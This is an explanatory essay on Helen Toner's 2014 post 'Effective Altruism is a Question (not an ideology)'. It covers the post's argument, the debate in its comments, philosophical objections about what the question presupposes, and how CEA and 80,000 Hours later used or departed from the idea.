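# Helen Toner's "Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)"

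## What the essay says and what prompted it

*Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* is a short essay that Helen Toner posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 October 2014. Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and then acting on the results. The name also refers to the movement of people who do this. Toner argues that the core of EA is the question "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?" rather than any particular finding about how to help. Any charity, career or problem to work on that the movement recommends is a provisional answer that better evidence could overturn.

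Toner was running EA Melbourne, a local discussion group, when she wrote the essay. She later became an AI policy researcher in Washington and sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. The Forum text is the only known version.

### Effective altruism in 2014

Effective altruism was only a few years old when Toner wrote the essay. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces the movement to two small nonprofits in Oxford. Giving What We Can began in 2009 to help people identify the most effective charities and commit a substantial part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours, named after the length of an average working life, followed two years later to help people answer the same kind of question about careers. Much of the concrete advice came from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that recommended programmes such as deworming and direct cash transfers to poor households.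 Many members also favoured "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary.

In EA, a cause is a broad problem that people can work on or give to. Toner mentions three that had wide support: extreme poverty, animals, and the welfare of future generations. Cause prioritisation means comparing causes to decide where extra money or work would do the most good. People usually compare them by asking how large each problem is, how much progress extra effort would bring, and how many others are already working on it. A terrible disease that attracts billions in funding can therefore rank below a smaller problem that nobody funds. Comparing causes is harder than comparing two malaria charities, because ranking malaria against factory farming requires deciding how much a chicken's suffering counts, which no trial can settle.

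Effective altruism came to include AI risk mainly through concern for future generations. AI risk is the danger that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. If people who are not yet born matter, then extinction would prevent all of their lives, and even slightly reducing its probability could outweigh a large benefit to people alive today. This is a reason to focus on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Some people thought AI was among the largest of these, and almost nobody was working on it.

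There was also a social route. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had worried about AI for years, and many of its supporters gathered on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. Some of them were also reading about charity. On the personal page *Effective altruism*, Issa Rice recalls hearing of EA through LessWrong in 2011 or 2012, probably in a post about GiveWell. Rice also remembers that GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, published a critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012, and that it became the most upvoted post on LessWrong up to that time.

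Karnofsky then changed his mind. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he put AI risk first among three topics on which his views had shifted "fairly dramatically". The other two were the potential of the ideas and people around EA, and how much weight to give metrics and "feedback loops" when judging a project. The shift on metrics and feedback loops bears directly on AI, since work to prevent something that has never happened produces few of either.

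Toner's essay falls between Karnofsky's two documents and does not mention AI. But in a Forum comment from about the same time, under the username Helen, she listed AI safety research (work to reduce AI risk) as an example of "differential progress", the attempt to speed up helpful developments relative to dangerous ones. Her other examples were animal rights activism and lobbying for the regulation of biotechnology and nanotechnology.

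### The argument and its three consequences

Toner begins with three questions a newcomer might ask: how to define effective altruism, what it claims, and which beliefs or actions make someone an effective altruist. She doesn't think any of them make sense. They would make sense for feminism, secularism, Islamism or libertarianism, because each of those movements answers a question. Feminists answer yes to the question of whether men and women should be equal. Secularists give the church no role in government, Islamists want a government under Islamic law, and libertarians want government to play a small part in private life. Supporters of any one movement would give slightly different answers, but together those answers would show what the movement stands for.

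Toner argues that EA differs from other movements because it is defined by a question rather than by particular answers. Introductions to EA tend to list conclusions, such as earning to give or helping people in poorer countries before people in richer ones. Toner accepts that EA thinking seems to lead to those conclusions and denies only that they are part of its core. Several commenters rejected the contrast with other movements, but most of her practical advice concerns how members should talk and behave.

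Toner's opening advice is to stop saying "effective altruist". People turn an "-ism" into an "-ist" without thinking, and usually it does no harm. Someone who says "I am a feminist" is stating a belief, and the statement can be true even if they have never achieved anything for women. But "effective" and "altruist" are ordinary words that listeners take literally, so a speaker who means that EA is important seems to be claiming that they do selfless things successfully, which may be false. Toner found the movement's name "slightly impudent" because it implies that other altruism is ineffective, and she thought it was much worse as a name for oneself.

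The label also invites questions about who qualifies, such as how much an effective altruist has to donate, or how one can justify spending money on anything beyond bare survival. Toner says these questions feel like they should have meaningful answers, but she doubts that looking for the answers is very useful. Without much conviction, she suggests "aspiring effective altruist", "interested in Effective Altruism" and "member of the Effective Altruism movement" as replacements, and asks readers for better ones.

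The linguistic point doesn't depend on the rest of the essay, since "effective altruist" would sound just as boastful if EA were a fixed creed. But if EA is a question, the boast is also hard to back up, because nobody is in a position to say they are doing the most good until someone has established how to do it. Toner comes close to saying this when she writes that "we still don't really know how to be effective altruists".

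Next she asks members to treat their favoured causes as best guesses. Her model is GiveWell, which revises its recommendations as its information improves and has never made deworming or cash transfers part of its identity. She thinks the popular causes became popular because each seemed to offer a big opportunity to do good. But they deserve their prominence only while that remains true, and when members' understanding changes, "our actions and priorities must also change". This is the essay's most demanding line, because it requires the movement to redirect people and money, which is much harder than admitting uncertainty.

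Members can therefore honestly tell outsiders that they would like to be persuaded that some other cause is better. Toner notes that EA had not worked out, for example, how to think about political change, what education does for poor children in the long run, or how to weigh research into cures against treatment now. So when a thoughtful newcomer brings up the cause they care about most, members should ask about it rather than announce that the best thing to do has already been found. She expects this to make newcomers take the group more seriously and to improve the group's choices, though only the second benefit requires members to be sincerely open to changing their minds.

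The essay closes by separating the question from the people who ask it. Toner can imagine someday disagreeing with those who identify with the "EA movement", but she can't imagine no longer trying to work out how to do the most good. Someone could therefore leave the EA community and still pursue that question.

### The quarrel over the label

A large share of the comments under the essay discussed what to use instead of the noun "effective altruist". Readers proposed "do-bester", "good-seeker", "pragmatic altruist" and "skeptical altruist", among others. One commenter already tried to keep "effective altruist" out of material for the general public, but warned that outsiders would use it anyway unless the movement gave them something equally memorable. Another recalled that early members chose "effective altruists" to replace "super-duper hardcore people" and had not intended the term for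 the public.

The best objection came from a donor with the username pappubahry, who argued that people would ask "Can I do this and still be a member of the Effective Altruism movement?" about as naturally as they would ask whether they could still be an "effective altruist". Any movement that makes demands will prompt that question, whatever its members call themselves. That seems right, and it removes one of Toner's two complaints about the label. Her other complaint was that people who use the label are claiming to have succeeded. Pappubahry was willing to make that claim, on the grounds that someone who gives to the most cost-effective charities they can find is effective, at least in terms of expected results. Pappubahry had donated a quarter of their salary for five years, and their gut reaction was "stop trying to take my noun phrase away". Toner agreed that "aspiring" didn't quite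 fit in that case, and was unsure whether the extra accuracy was worth giving up a much clearer name.

A commenter called Kerry defended the label, arguing that identities motivate the people who hold them and help ideas spread, so people who want a movement to grow should want its members to have one. Toner accepted nearly all of this, including the benefits for community and commitment, but denied that the identity needed this particular name. Kerry conceded that the name can be elitist and condescending, but had never seen a better one.

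Toner explained in this exchange what had prompted the essay. She cared especially about EA's first impression on people who might go on to have a large impact, and she expected them to be more analytical, better informed and more sceptical than most. At EA Melbourne she had often seen such people recoil from a group that met every few weeks to talk and called itself effective and altruistic. They were also put off when members claimed, as many did at first, that the best way to improve the world was to earn as much as possible and donate to global health charities. She did not want EA to get "stuck on one object-level strategy", meaning one specific answer to its question.

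This is one organiser's impression, not based on a count, but it helps explain the disagreement with pappubahry, who had never been to a local meetup and had wondered what they were like. Pappubahry had been picturing committed donors, while the organiser had in mind curious people who had mostly not done anything yet. Pappubahry replied that if much of EA in such places was occasional conversation, then "effective altruist" was indeed a dubious term for everyone in the room.

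### What Toner would have changed

Robert Wiblin, who later interviewed Toner for the 80,000 Hours podcast, agreed that no set of conclusions should define EA, but thought the question also needed a method. The method he described under the essay included impartiality, meaning that everyone counts equally or nearly so and non-human animals deserve some weight. It also included an open-minded willingness to compare all the options, the humility not to assume one's own conclusions are better than other people's, the use of evidence and reason to persuade, and a willingness to act on what one finds.

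Toner called this a great comment and said that a rewritten version would include Wiblin's list. That would change the essay more than her friendly reply suggests. Someone can look for an answer with open-mindedness and humility while holding almost any moral view, but impartiality is itself a moral view. A person who thinks they owe far more to their own family or country than to strangers can sincerely ask how to do the most good, yet they would not meet the first item on the list, impartiality.

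She also said that she would make her purpose clearer. The post reads as though it offers a formal definition of EA, but she had meant instead to change the feeling and connotations around EA and how people in it thought about it. Read that way, the essay is advice to members about what attitude to take, and evidence about how they behave can show that they have not taken the advice but cannot refute it.

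Kerry and pappubahry had both suggested that EA does answer the question of what to do with one's life, and that its answer is to do as much good as possible. Toner replied that if that were the core idea, her whole post would be incorrect, but she didn't think it was. She loved that EA, or perhaps her own interpretation of it, was "driven by curiosity and compassion, not moralising".

### Toner's later career and remarks on EA

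Toner went on to work mostly on AI. According to her biography at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA causes, then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. She also helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. She has been at CSET since it opened in 2019. She became its interim executive director on 2 September 2025 and is now its executive director.

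OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment to its board in September 2021. In November 2023 she was one of four directors who voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Robison (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the dispute brought this little-known academic sudden and mostly unflattering attention. In a late 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she enjoys translating between "the weirdo existential risk community in the Bay Area" and Washington's more staid national security community.

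Toner's most direct later comments on EA date from July 2022, when she wrote on the Forum about committed members who become disillusioned and drift away. She placed herself partly among them. She also took back some of the 2014 essay, which she now saw as describing an aspiration rather than how EA actually works.

In the discussion that followed, Toner said that three to five people she knew had inspired the post, and that at least three more had since told her it matched their experience. She guessed that she knew 150 to 250 people in EA, but warned against concluding that the problem was rare, because people who had left completely would not be reading the Forum. She also criticized how the movement introduced itself, parodying the default pitch as saying that EA people work out how to do the most good, and "here are the 4 possibilities we've come up with, take your pick". She would rather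 start with the reason for thinking that some ways of helping do far more than others, then give a concrete example, such as how much further a donation goes in a poor country, and only then bring up the stranger conclusions as ideas worth considering.

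## Whether a question can define a movement

Toner never sets her argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. An ideology gets its identity from the answer it gives to some question.
2. EA gets its identity from a question.
3. A movement that gets its identity from a question doesn't require its members to accept any doctrine.
4. So EA is not an ideology.

### Turning the question round

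Kerry and pappubahry objected under *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* that EA tells people what to do with their lives. Their objection is aimed at the first two premises. Pappubahry's version of EA's answer was softer than Kerry's, because it also accepted "a decent step" towards doing all the good one can. Pappubahry said that people have to accept some such answer before they ask how to do the most good.

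Pappubahry also argued the reverse, that feminism can be described as a question. Feminists start from the belief that men and women should be equal, then ask how society makes them unequal and how to remake it. Libertarianism can be described this way too, since a libertarian can ask how to run roads and courts with as little government as possible. Kerry didn't know of any method for deciding which description of EA was right, and there may not be one. Almost every movement has something its members take for granted and something they are still working out, and a writer can emphasize either.

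Toner replied that none of the introductions to EA she had linked to mentions what anyone "should" do. EA organisations do encourage people to donate, but she thought this had a simpler explanation: it is now unusually easy to improve lives with money, and anyone who holds values has a reason to spread them. She found the idea of building her own life around persuading others to do good "very off-putting".

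Kerry suspected that the introductions left out "should" as "a PR move, not a philosophical move". Later evidence supports both readings. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) explains why the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and its Forum, chose a definition with no duty to give. MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, gives the philosophical reason that how to do the most good with a given sum is a separate question from how much anyone has to give, and people who disagree about the second can still work together on the first. But MacAskill also says that a duty would put people off, and that Giving What We Can got better results from presenting its pledge as an "opportunity" than as an "obligation".

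Leaders and ordinary members seem to have differed on whether EA involves obligation. In a 2015 survey of EA leaders, 80 per cent wanted no required sacrifice in the definition. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5 per cent thought of EA more as a "moral duty" or "obligation", while 37.7 per cent chose "opportunity". The wording of the options strongly affected the answers. In 2015, when members could also choose "both", 42 per cent did and only 21 per cent chose "obligation" alone. The figures are rough because anyone in the community could fill in the member surveys, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that "should" plays no part in the movement. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work on poverty helped to inspire EA, used the word in his 2015 definition: "we should do the most good we can".

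Toner's reply shows that EA can do without a claim about obligation. Someone can ask how to do the most good out of curiosity or compassion, and plenty of members apparently do. But the reply doesn't establish a contrast with other movements, because a feminist could also drop "should" and describe feminism as the project of finding out what would make men and women equal and then doing it. Feminism would still have content. And a member of EA who feels no duty still thinks that doing more good is worth the effort, which is an answer, though a mild one. Kerry added that questions don't usually give people an identity or make them change their lives, and EA sometimes does both.

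EA still differs from feminism in one way. A feminist who decided that malaria mattered more than equality between the sexes, and went to work on malaria, would have taken up a different project, while a member of EA who switched from malaria to factory farming would still be doing EA. Toner was right that EA doesn't decide in advance which problem to work on. Whether it can leave that open without any doctrine depends on the assumptions built into its question.

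### What the question takes for granted

A presupposition is something that must be true for a question to have a proper answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" If there was no meeting, "yes" and "no" are both wrong. The helpful reply is "The meeting did not take place", which philosophers call a corrective answer because it rejects the presupposition.

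In 2019 James Fodor, who wrote as someone wanting to strengthen the movement, argued on the Forum that "How can I do the most good?" carries assumptions of this kind. Fodor named three. There is, at least in principle, some way to compare the value of different causes. Maximising the good consequences of our actions is of central importance. And historical connections between us and the people we might help don't matter much when we decide what to do. Someone asking the question may never have thought about any of these, but Fodor held that they tacitly accept them by asking it and not another. Other ethical traditions would start from other questions:

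- An ethics of duty: what do we owe to people in extreme poverty, animals in factory farms or future generations?
- Virtue ethics: what would a virtuous person do to help them?
- Marxism and other critical theories: which oppressive social systems cause the most suffering, and how can people dismantle them?
- Contractarian ethics, which bases morality on terms that people could agree to: how should institutions be set up to represent the interests of all persons, or of all sentient creatures?

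Fodor expected members to reply that these are only narrower versions of the EA question, and rejected that reply. He seems clearly right about the question of duty. If I owe a neighbour $100, I still owe it even if a charity would make better use of the money. The Marxist question is closer to EA's, since someone might want to dismantle an oppressive system because that would do the most good.

Only one of Fodor's three assumptions is a presupposition in the strict sense, though. Suppose a donor can either restore the sight of a hundred people or save two people from dying of malaria. If neither option is better and they aren't equally good either, then there may be no "most good" to do, and the right reply is to correct the question's assumption that there is. But the question can have an answer even if the assumptions about maximising and historical ties are false. "What is the quickest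 way to the station?" has a correct answer even for someone who would rather walk through the park. Similarly, a person could find out how to do the most good and then decide to repair an old wrong instead.

Still, people who build a movement around a question would normally intend to act on the answer. The assumptions about maximising and historical ties come from making the question central to what people do together. Fodor's point is therefore less a matter of logic than it first appears, but it still counts against Toner because she was describing a movement.

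Having presuppositions doesn't make EA an ideology. The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood held that every question involves a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) explains that he wanted metaphysics to become the study of the basic presuppositions behind different forms of enquiry, including history and natural science. If presuppositions were enough to make an ideology, physics would be an ideology too. It matters much more whether thoughtful people reject EA's particular presuppositions.

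In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Alice Crary (2021) argues that talk of doing the "most good" is confused. Crary calls false the philosopher Jeff McMahan's claim that EA is "independent of any theoretical commitments". In Crary's view, the phrase "most good" seems to make sense only to people who already believe that the value of an act's results makes it right, and that one can judge this value from no particular point of view.

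Crary prefers an approach that draws on Philippa Foot and other women who studied philosophy at Oxford around the Second World War. On this approach, acting rightly means responding well to the situation one is in, sometimes by helping people and sometimes by giving people what they are owed. Crary would say that someone who rightly pays a debt, when the money could have helped a needier stranger, has brought about the morally best outcome rather than accepted a slightly worse one for the sake of a rule.

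Pummer and MacAskill's encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* (2019) contains a reply to this. By "good" they mean people's well-being, at least tentatively, and they think any plausible moral theory has to make sense of benefiting others. Crary can agree with that much, since benevolence is one of the aims Crary recognises. Pummer and MacAskill also allow that the best options for fighting poverty, helping animals and protecting the far future might not be comparable. Members could then choose any option as long as no comparable option is better. The project would have little left to do if hardly any options were comparable, but they find it implausible that so few are.

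This narrows the question, which makes it intelligible even to Crary. "How can I most benefit others?" doesn't cover what to do when benefiting others conflicts with giving someone what they are owed. A person can ask it without being confused about morality, but a movement that makes it the main question has taken a view about which part of morality most needs attention.

### Deciding what counts as good

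Toner's question can't define a movement until someone specifies what "good" means. MacAskill points out that if any view of the good will do, white supremacists could count as practising EA. Amy Berg's *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?* (2018) gives a milder example. Chuck lives in a wealthy community with good health care, and he donates to his sister's organisation, which works effectively to improve reproductive care there. He values both the cause and his sister's work, so he is doing very well if "the most good" means the most good by his own values. The main EA organisations would tell him that his money could do far more good elsewhere. Berg concludes that EA loses its coherence if it gives up the impartial good as its single standard.

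MacAskill defines EA as two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with given resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. He says that neither is a moral claim, but the definition still comes with commitments. Members try to maximise the good. They rely on scientific method, understood broadly enough to include theoretical models and rigorous argument. They also tentatively take "the good" to be well-being, with everyone's counting equally.

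The impartiality and well-being part of MacAskill's definition excludes people who value art or biodiversity for its own sake, or who think their compatriots' welfare counts for more than foreigners'. It leaves room for people who give extra weight to the worst off, and for disagreement about how much animals count. MacAskill would revise the definition if members came to believe that the best way to do good might involve something other than well-being. The leaders were less united on this part than on the rest. 52.5 per cent wanted it included and 25 per cent didn't.

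These commitments also explain the openness that Toner valued, which makes that openness a result of the movement's doctrine rather than a sign that it has none. MacAskill says that being open to any cause follows "straightforwardly" from maximising and from counting everyone's well-being equally. If more well-being is always better and it doesn't matter whose it is, members have no reason to stay with a cause once they find a better one.

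Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, defends that doctrine and thinks everyone should share EA's basic goals. Chappell's mild version holds that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central projects, but it doesn't demand all of anyone's resources, and it allows moral limits on what people may do in pursuit of the good. An American who feels a special duty to protect compatriots from racism could meet that duty first and then give to fight malaria in Nigeria. Chappell replies to radicals that EA principles favour trying to change the whole system if the evidence supports doing so, and that otherwise radicals have no good reason to prefer it.

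That last answer works only against people who want to change the system for the sake of the results. For people who think they owe that change to the system's victims, Chappell has only the suggestion about meeting special duties first. Chappell also says that the core principles would be truisms if people didn't neglect them so widely, but one of Chappell's own examples shows that some people reject them. The chief executive of Oxfam GB objected to applying EA thinking to all of the charity's programmes, because working only where schooling was cheap, as in Bangladesh, would mean abandoning children in South Sudan, where the same money could send only a few to school. Chappell replies that educating 100 children in South Sudan when the money could have educated 1,000 in Bangladesh abandons 900 more children.

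Chappell may well be right about this, but the reply argues for one moral position against another. A belief that is mild, true and fit for everyone to share is still a belief. Arguing that EA's beliefs fit this description seems a better defence of EA than saying it has no doctrine.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how far these commitments can guide a donor. The donor has $1 million. One charity saves a life for every $5,000, about what Chappell reports for GiveWell's top charities, so the gift would save 200 people. The money could instead fund a project that would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. (Nobody could measure so small a change, and the number is only for the arithmetic.) The expected number of lives the project saves is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability.

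| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by the extinction project |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8 billion | 8 |
| Future people | 1 trillion | 1,000 |

The charity comes out ahead, 200 to 8, if only living people count. If future people count equally, it comes out behind, 200 to 1,000, or 200 to 1,008 when living people are included.

The question settles part of this, because it requires the donor to compare how much good each gift does and choose the one that does more. Once the donor also accepts that everyone counts equally, it can't matter that the 200 people live nearby, or that the donor's country once colonised theirs.

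Neither the question nor the definition determines which row of the table to use. MacAskill's formal statement of impartiality only compares outcomes that contain exactly the same people, and the outcomes here differ by a trillion people. One donor may think it is good to bring happy people into existence, and another may think it is neither good nor bad. Both can sincerely ask how to do the most good and still fund different things. Chappell favours a position in between, which gives extra weight to people who already exist and some weight to additional good lives. With these numbers, the two gifts are equally good if a future person counts for about 19 per cent as much as a living one.

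The donor also has to decide whether to trust expected values. A person could reasonably prefer 200 nearly certain rescues to a tiny chance of preventing a vast loss. The comparison also depends heavily on the estimated reduction in risk. If the project reduces the risk by one in ten billion, it saves about 100 expected lives, fewer than the 200 rescues, even if every future person counts in full.

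Pummer and MacAskill say that EA "does not presuppose answers to these questions" and that working out the answers is part of the project. The example supports this, but it also shows how much depends on the answers. If Earth could support about ten million billion people over the next billion years, a figure they mention, the extinction project would save ten million expected lives. So the question leaves the choice of cause open, as Toner said. But nobody can spend the $1 million without adopting some view about future people and small probabilities, and the same is true of a movement deciding how to spend its budget.

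### The essay as an aspiration

Toner did not mean the essay as a formal definition, and a later reviewer on the Forum read it as a picture of what the movement "aspires to be", not necessarily an accurate description. Most of the objections about presuppositions have little force against this reading, since "hold your causes loosely" can be good advice whatever the question presupposes. The reviewer said the essay had helped them feel they belonged in EA when their guesses about how to do the most good often differed greatly from those of the people they knew there.

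The reviewer wanted members to unite around principles, such as the idea that all people deserve moral consideration, rather than conclusions, such as the importance of AI safety. But they admitted in a footnote that "future lives are worthy of moral consideration" might reasonably go in either group. This is nearly the same belief that decides where the $1 million goes. A movement that counts it as a principle has already accepted much of the case for preventing extinction, even though it can still describe itself as open about causes.

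Reading the essay as an aspiration also loses the title's contrast between a question and an ideology, since some feminists and libertarians surely aspire to hold their conclusions loosely too. Another commenter, whom the essay had influenced a lot in about 2015, reread it later and thought it blurred "what the world is like" with "what I want the world to be like". "EA is a question" has to describe the movement for members to use it as an answer to someone who calls EA an ideology. If it is an aspiration, the critic may share it and still doubt that members live up to it.

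## How the movement has used the description

### How the phrase spread

People in EA began linking to Toner's essay within two months of its publication and have kept doing so. By May 2024, 96 other posts and comments on the EA Forum and LessWrong linked to it, about 40 of them from 2022. Most of the titles concern EA itself, such as its name, its media policy, and whether it should be a "big tent". Hardly any are about malaria or AI. People seem to link to the essay when they are arguing about what the movement is.

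Organisers also linked to the essay in two November 2018 posts introducing a new version of the Forum, and the introductory handbook links to it on a further-reading page. Even Fodor's 2019 reply, *Effective altruism is an ideology, not just a question*, called the essay "widely-cited".

In 2022 the Forum held a vote on the most useful and important posts from EA's first decade. Toner's essay won one of five second prizes, worth $1,000. Lizka, who announced the winners in *Results from the First Decade Review* (2022), called the phrase "aspirational", a motto for keeping the movement on track, and said it had become central to her own attitude towards EA. First prize went to Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead, who argued that EA had put too much faith in aid programmes that can be tested in randomised trials and had neglected economic growth. Voters put a criticism of the movement's favourite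 charities at the top, which is some evidence of openness, although voting for a criticism is easier than moving money because of it.

Readers valued the essay most for making them feel free to disagree. Sophia, whose review of it won a $250 prize, had felt at home in EA while doubting or not fully understanding its usual conclusions. But she thought the essay had probably convinced her only because people she met in EA talked the same way.

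Someone who met members who didn't fit the description could feel misled by it. *Is EA a question, or a community based around ideology?* (2022) draws on a year its writer spent around EA after taking a fellowship at Vox. The writer kept hearing that EA was a question, but in conversation people sometimes dismissed the writer's ideas and appealed to authority. The writer was more sceptical than most members about predicting the long-term future, and found it "frustrating and confusing" that a community could preach moral uncertainty and then dismiss anyone who wasn't a strong believer in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

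The author did not object to ideologies as such. They came from a religious background, respected communities built around shared beliefs, and liked to know what those beliefs were before starting a discussion. If EA was such a community, the author only wanted its leaders to say so.

### CEA's principles-first policy

In August 2024 something very close to Toner's claim became official policy at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Zachary Robinson, who had become chief executive that February, wrote that EA "is bigger than any one cause area" and that its value lies in asking how best to help others, along with the principles it offers for approaching that question. Robinson called this approach "principles-first" and listed four principles:

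- **Scope sensitivity:** saving a thousand lives is a lot more important than saving ten.
- **Scout mindset:** people should try to find out what is true rather than defend their own ideas.
- **Impartiality:** help should go to those who need it most, without favouring people who are similar to us or close at hand.
- **Recognition of tradeoffs:** time and money are limited, so people have to choose.

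This position is more candid than "EA is a question" because it makes explicit which beliefs come with the question. Robinson adds that, in practice, impartiality often means focusing on people in low-income countries, animals and future generations, and so introduces the disputed belief about future people as an application of that principle.

Under this policy, CEA accepts people from many causes at its EA Global conferences, including unusual ones if the applicant can make a case for them, and it doesn't approve or reject Forum posts according to the cause they favour. Robinson's main argument for the policy is that people united by principles can change direction when the world changes. Robinson thinks a community devoted only to making AI safe would be worse at noticing a neighbouring problem, such as whether digital minds can suffer. In a 2019 survey, 42 per cent of respondents said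 they had favoured a different cause when they first joined.

Robinson is one of them. A friend spent years trying to interest Robinson in AI safety and got nowhere. Robinson then took a job at Open Philanthropy, attracted by a career devoted to helping others as much as possible rather than by any particular cause, and at first still thought of AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros". Robinson's view changed through many hours of conversation with people who shared the principles, often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. This is a good example of listening to the other side, but Robinson also joined with an open question and ended up with the answer that the people around them already favoured, and an outsider can't tell the difference.

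That answer took up much of the 2023 conferences. On EA Global's three main stages, 33 per cent of the content spanned causes, with sessions on topics such as skills or how to compare problems. Of the rest, 64 per cent was about existential risk, 21 per cent about global health and development, and 15 per cent about animal welfare. So existential risk made up about 43 per cent of all main-stage content, roughly three times as much as global health. Including workshops and meetups would raise the cross-cause share. CEA's introductory course has a similar tilt. Its first three weeks use global health and animal welfare to teach general ideas about doing good. The next three cover longtermism, AI risk and the thesis that this may be the most important century in history. The course ends with thinking for yourself and less common causes.

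A tilt like this doesn't contradict the policy. If the best current answer is to reduce existential risk, a movement that takes its question seriously should spend a lot of time on it. The important issue is how CEA arrived at that answer, and Robinson is open about the influences. One is CEA's staff, who ranked existential risk first in an informal survey. Another is funding, most of which came from an Open Philanthropy team that works mainly on risks from emerging technologies. Robinson would feel it was wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals. CEA also gives weight to the views of people who have thought hard about comparing causes, and here Robinson worries about an echo chamber. Surveys of attendees at the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of leading figures in EA, could justify focusing more on existential risk. CEA might then invite more people who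 work on it, and the next survey would favour it even more strongly.

Robinson concluded too quickly that it wasn't essential to settle how much weight the experts should get, since staff and funders pointed the same way. One commenter under Robinson's post pointed out that the three influences aren't independent, because what CEA can get funding for affects who wants to work there, and the staff's views affect which experts they trust. If one funder's priorities helped to shape all three groups' views, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

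When another commenter asked whether the community's own views should count, Robinson said they should probably be one consideration among many, with more weight for people who had thought more about the subject. Robinson saw the same problem with counting those views, because if events and jobs make it easier for people who favour some causes to get involved, the community's priorities partly result from what organisations like CEA have already done.

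### 80,000 Hours chooses AI

In March 2025, by contrast, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its effort into helping people work on AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. It changed its approach because its staff now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were fixed.

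The organisation kept its old articles online and continued to list jobs outside AI, though with a higher bar. But it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, and it generally wouldn't publish new articles unrelated to AGI. It answered "No — not at all" when asked whether its values had changed. It described the decision as a bet that might fail, made for the same impartial reasons as before.

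Toner asked for this sort of response to new information. But she also wanted members to stay honestly open to other causes, which is hard for an organisation that has stopped researching them. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described young newcomer thought the focus on AI might be justified but was wary of how little say the community had.

A critic accused 80,000 Hours of declaring the analysis finished. Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's web programme, replied that it is "not done". The chief executive had recently spent several weeks trying to work out which problems within AI were most pressing, such as AI systems escaping human control, people using AI to seize power, or the welfare of digital minds. Staff were still arguing about how much these problems differed in importance. Koehler also said that 80,000 Hours had always needed some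 stand-in for doing good, since nobody can aim at "the good" directly. That stand-in used to be career changes in general, and now it was people helping AGI go well.

These are real disagreements, and the choice between the options could matter a great deal, but every option on the list is about AI. The staff have gone from asking which problem people should work on to asking which part of the AI problem they should work on. Koehler would love to see more research comparing causes, but an organisation that now puts its effort into one cause is unlikely to produce much of it.

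CEA didn't follow. Its chief of staff said that 80,000 Hours was putting EA's principles into practice by responding to new information, even if CEA might disagree about particulars, and that CEA would help to fill some of the gaps. In *Stewardship* (2025), Robinson and the chief of staff set out CEA's plan for 2025 and 2026 and explicitly rejected "becoming an AI org". Instead, CEA would try to increase the number of people applying EA's principles, improve EA's reputation and find a wider range of funders. The two organisations started from nearly the same principles and made opposite choices, which is at least some evidence that the principles don't determine the result.

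### Besceli's critique

The plan to grow prompted the most detailed recent criticism of how the movement uses Toner's phrase, Harri Besceli's *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, published in May 2026. Besceli worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and at a related grantmaking fund until March 2026. Besceli supports the principles-first idea but argues that CEA isn't following it, and thinks EA is "losing its question-nature" and, in that sense, dying.

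The best evidence comes from Besceli's work managing CEA's grants to local groups between 2018 and 2021. The main test of a group was whether its members had gone on to get jobs that looked high-impact, and organisers who wanted their funding renewed knew this. Many of these organisers also gave members one-to-one career advice. Besceli compares them to a university careers counsellor whose own job depends on how many students enter particular professions, and now considers the arrangement a mistake. "How can I do the most good?" is no longer an open question if the organiser already knows where the newcomer ought to end up.

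Besceli couldn't say how much harm this did, or whether funders still judge groups the same way. A commenter on the former Vox fellow's 2022 essay lent the account some support, having met several organisers who were disappointed that their members weren't moving into EA jobs. But an organiser from Lund replied to Besceli that their group had a broad set of goals regardless of what would please CEA, and thought most groups were similar.

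Besceli's second argument is that EA becomes more uniform because of who leaves. Some people accept EA's principles but doubt its usual conclusions, or its preference for numbers and economic reasoning. Others see them as less "aligned", and they find it harder to get jobs and funding, so they have less reason to take part. As they gradually leave, the remaining members agree with each other more, without anyone having been persuaded. Besceli expects recruitment to speed this up, because it is easier to interest people who already agree. Long-standing members leave too, partly because a system built to move newcomers into jobs has little to offer someone who already has one.

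Besceli also objects to how CEA talks about EA's reputation. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to EA causes. In its plan, CEA treats the aftermath largely as damage to a brand and calls for "honest and positive messaging". Besceli replies that EA's leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried, so people had good reason to lose some trust in them. And if something true about EA isn't positive, CEA will have to choose between honest messaging and positive messaging.

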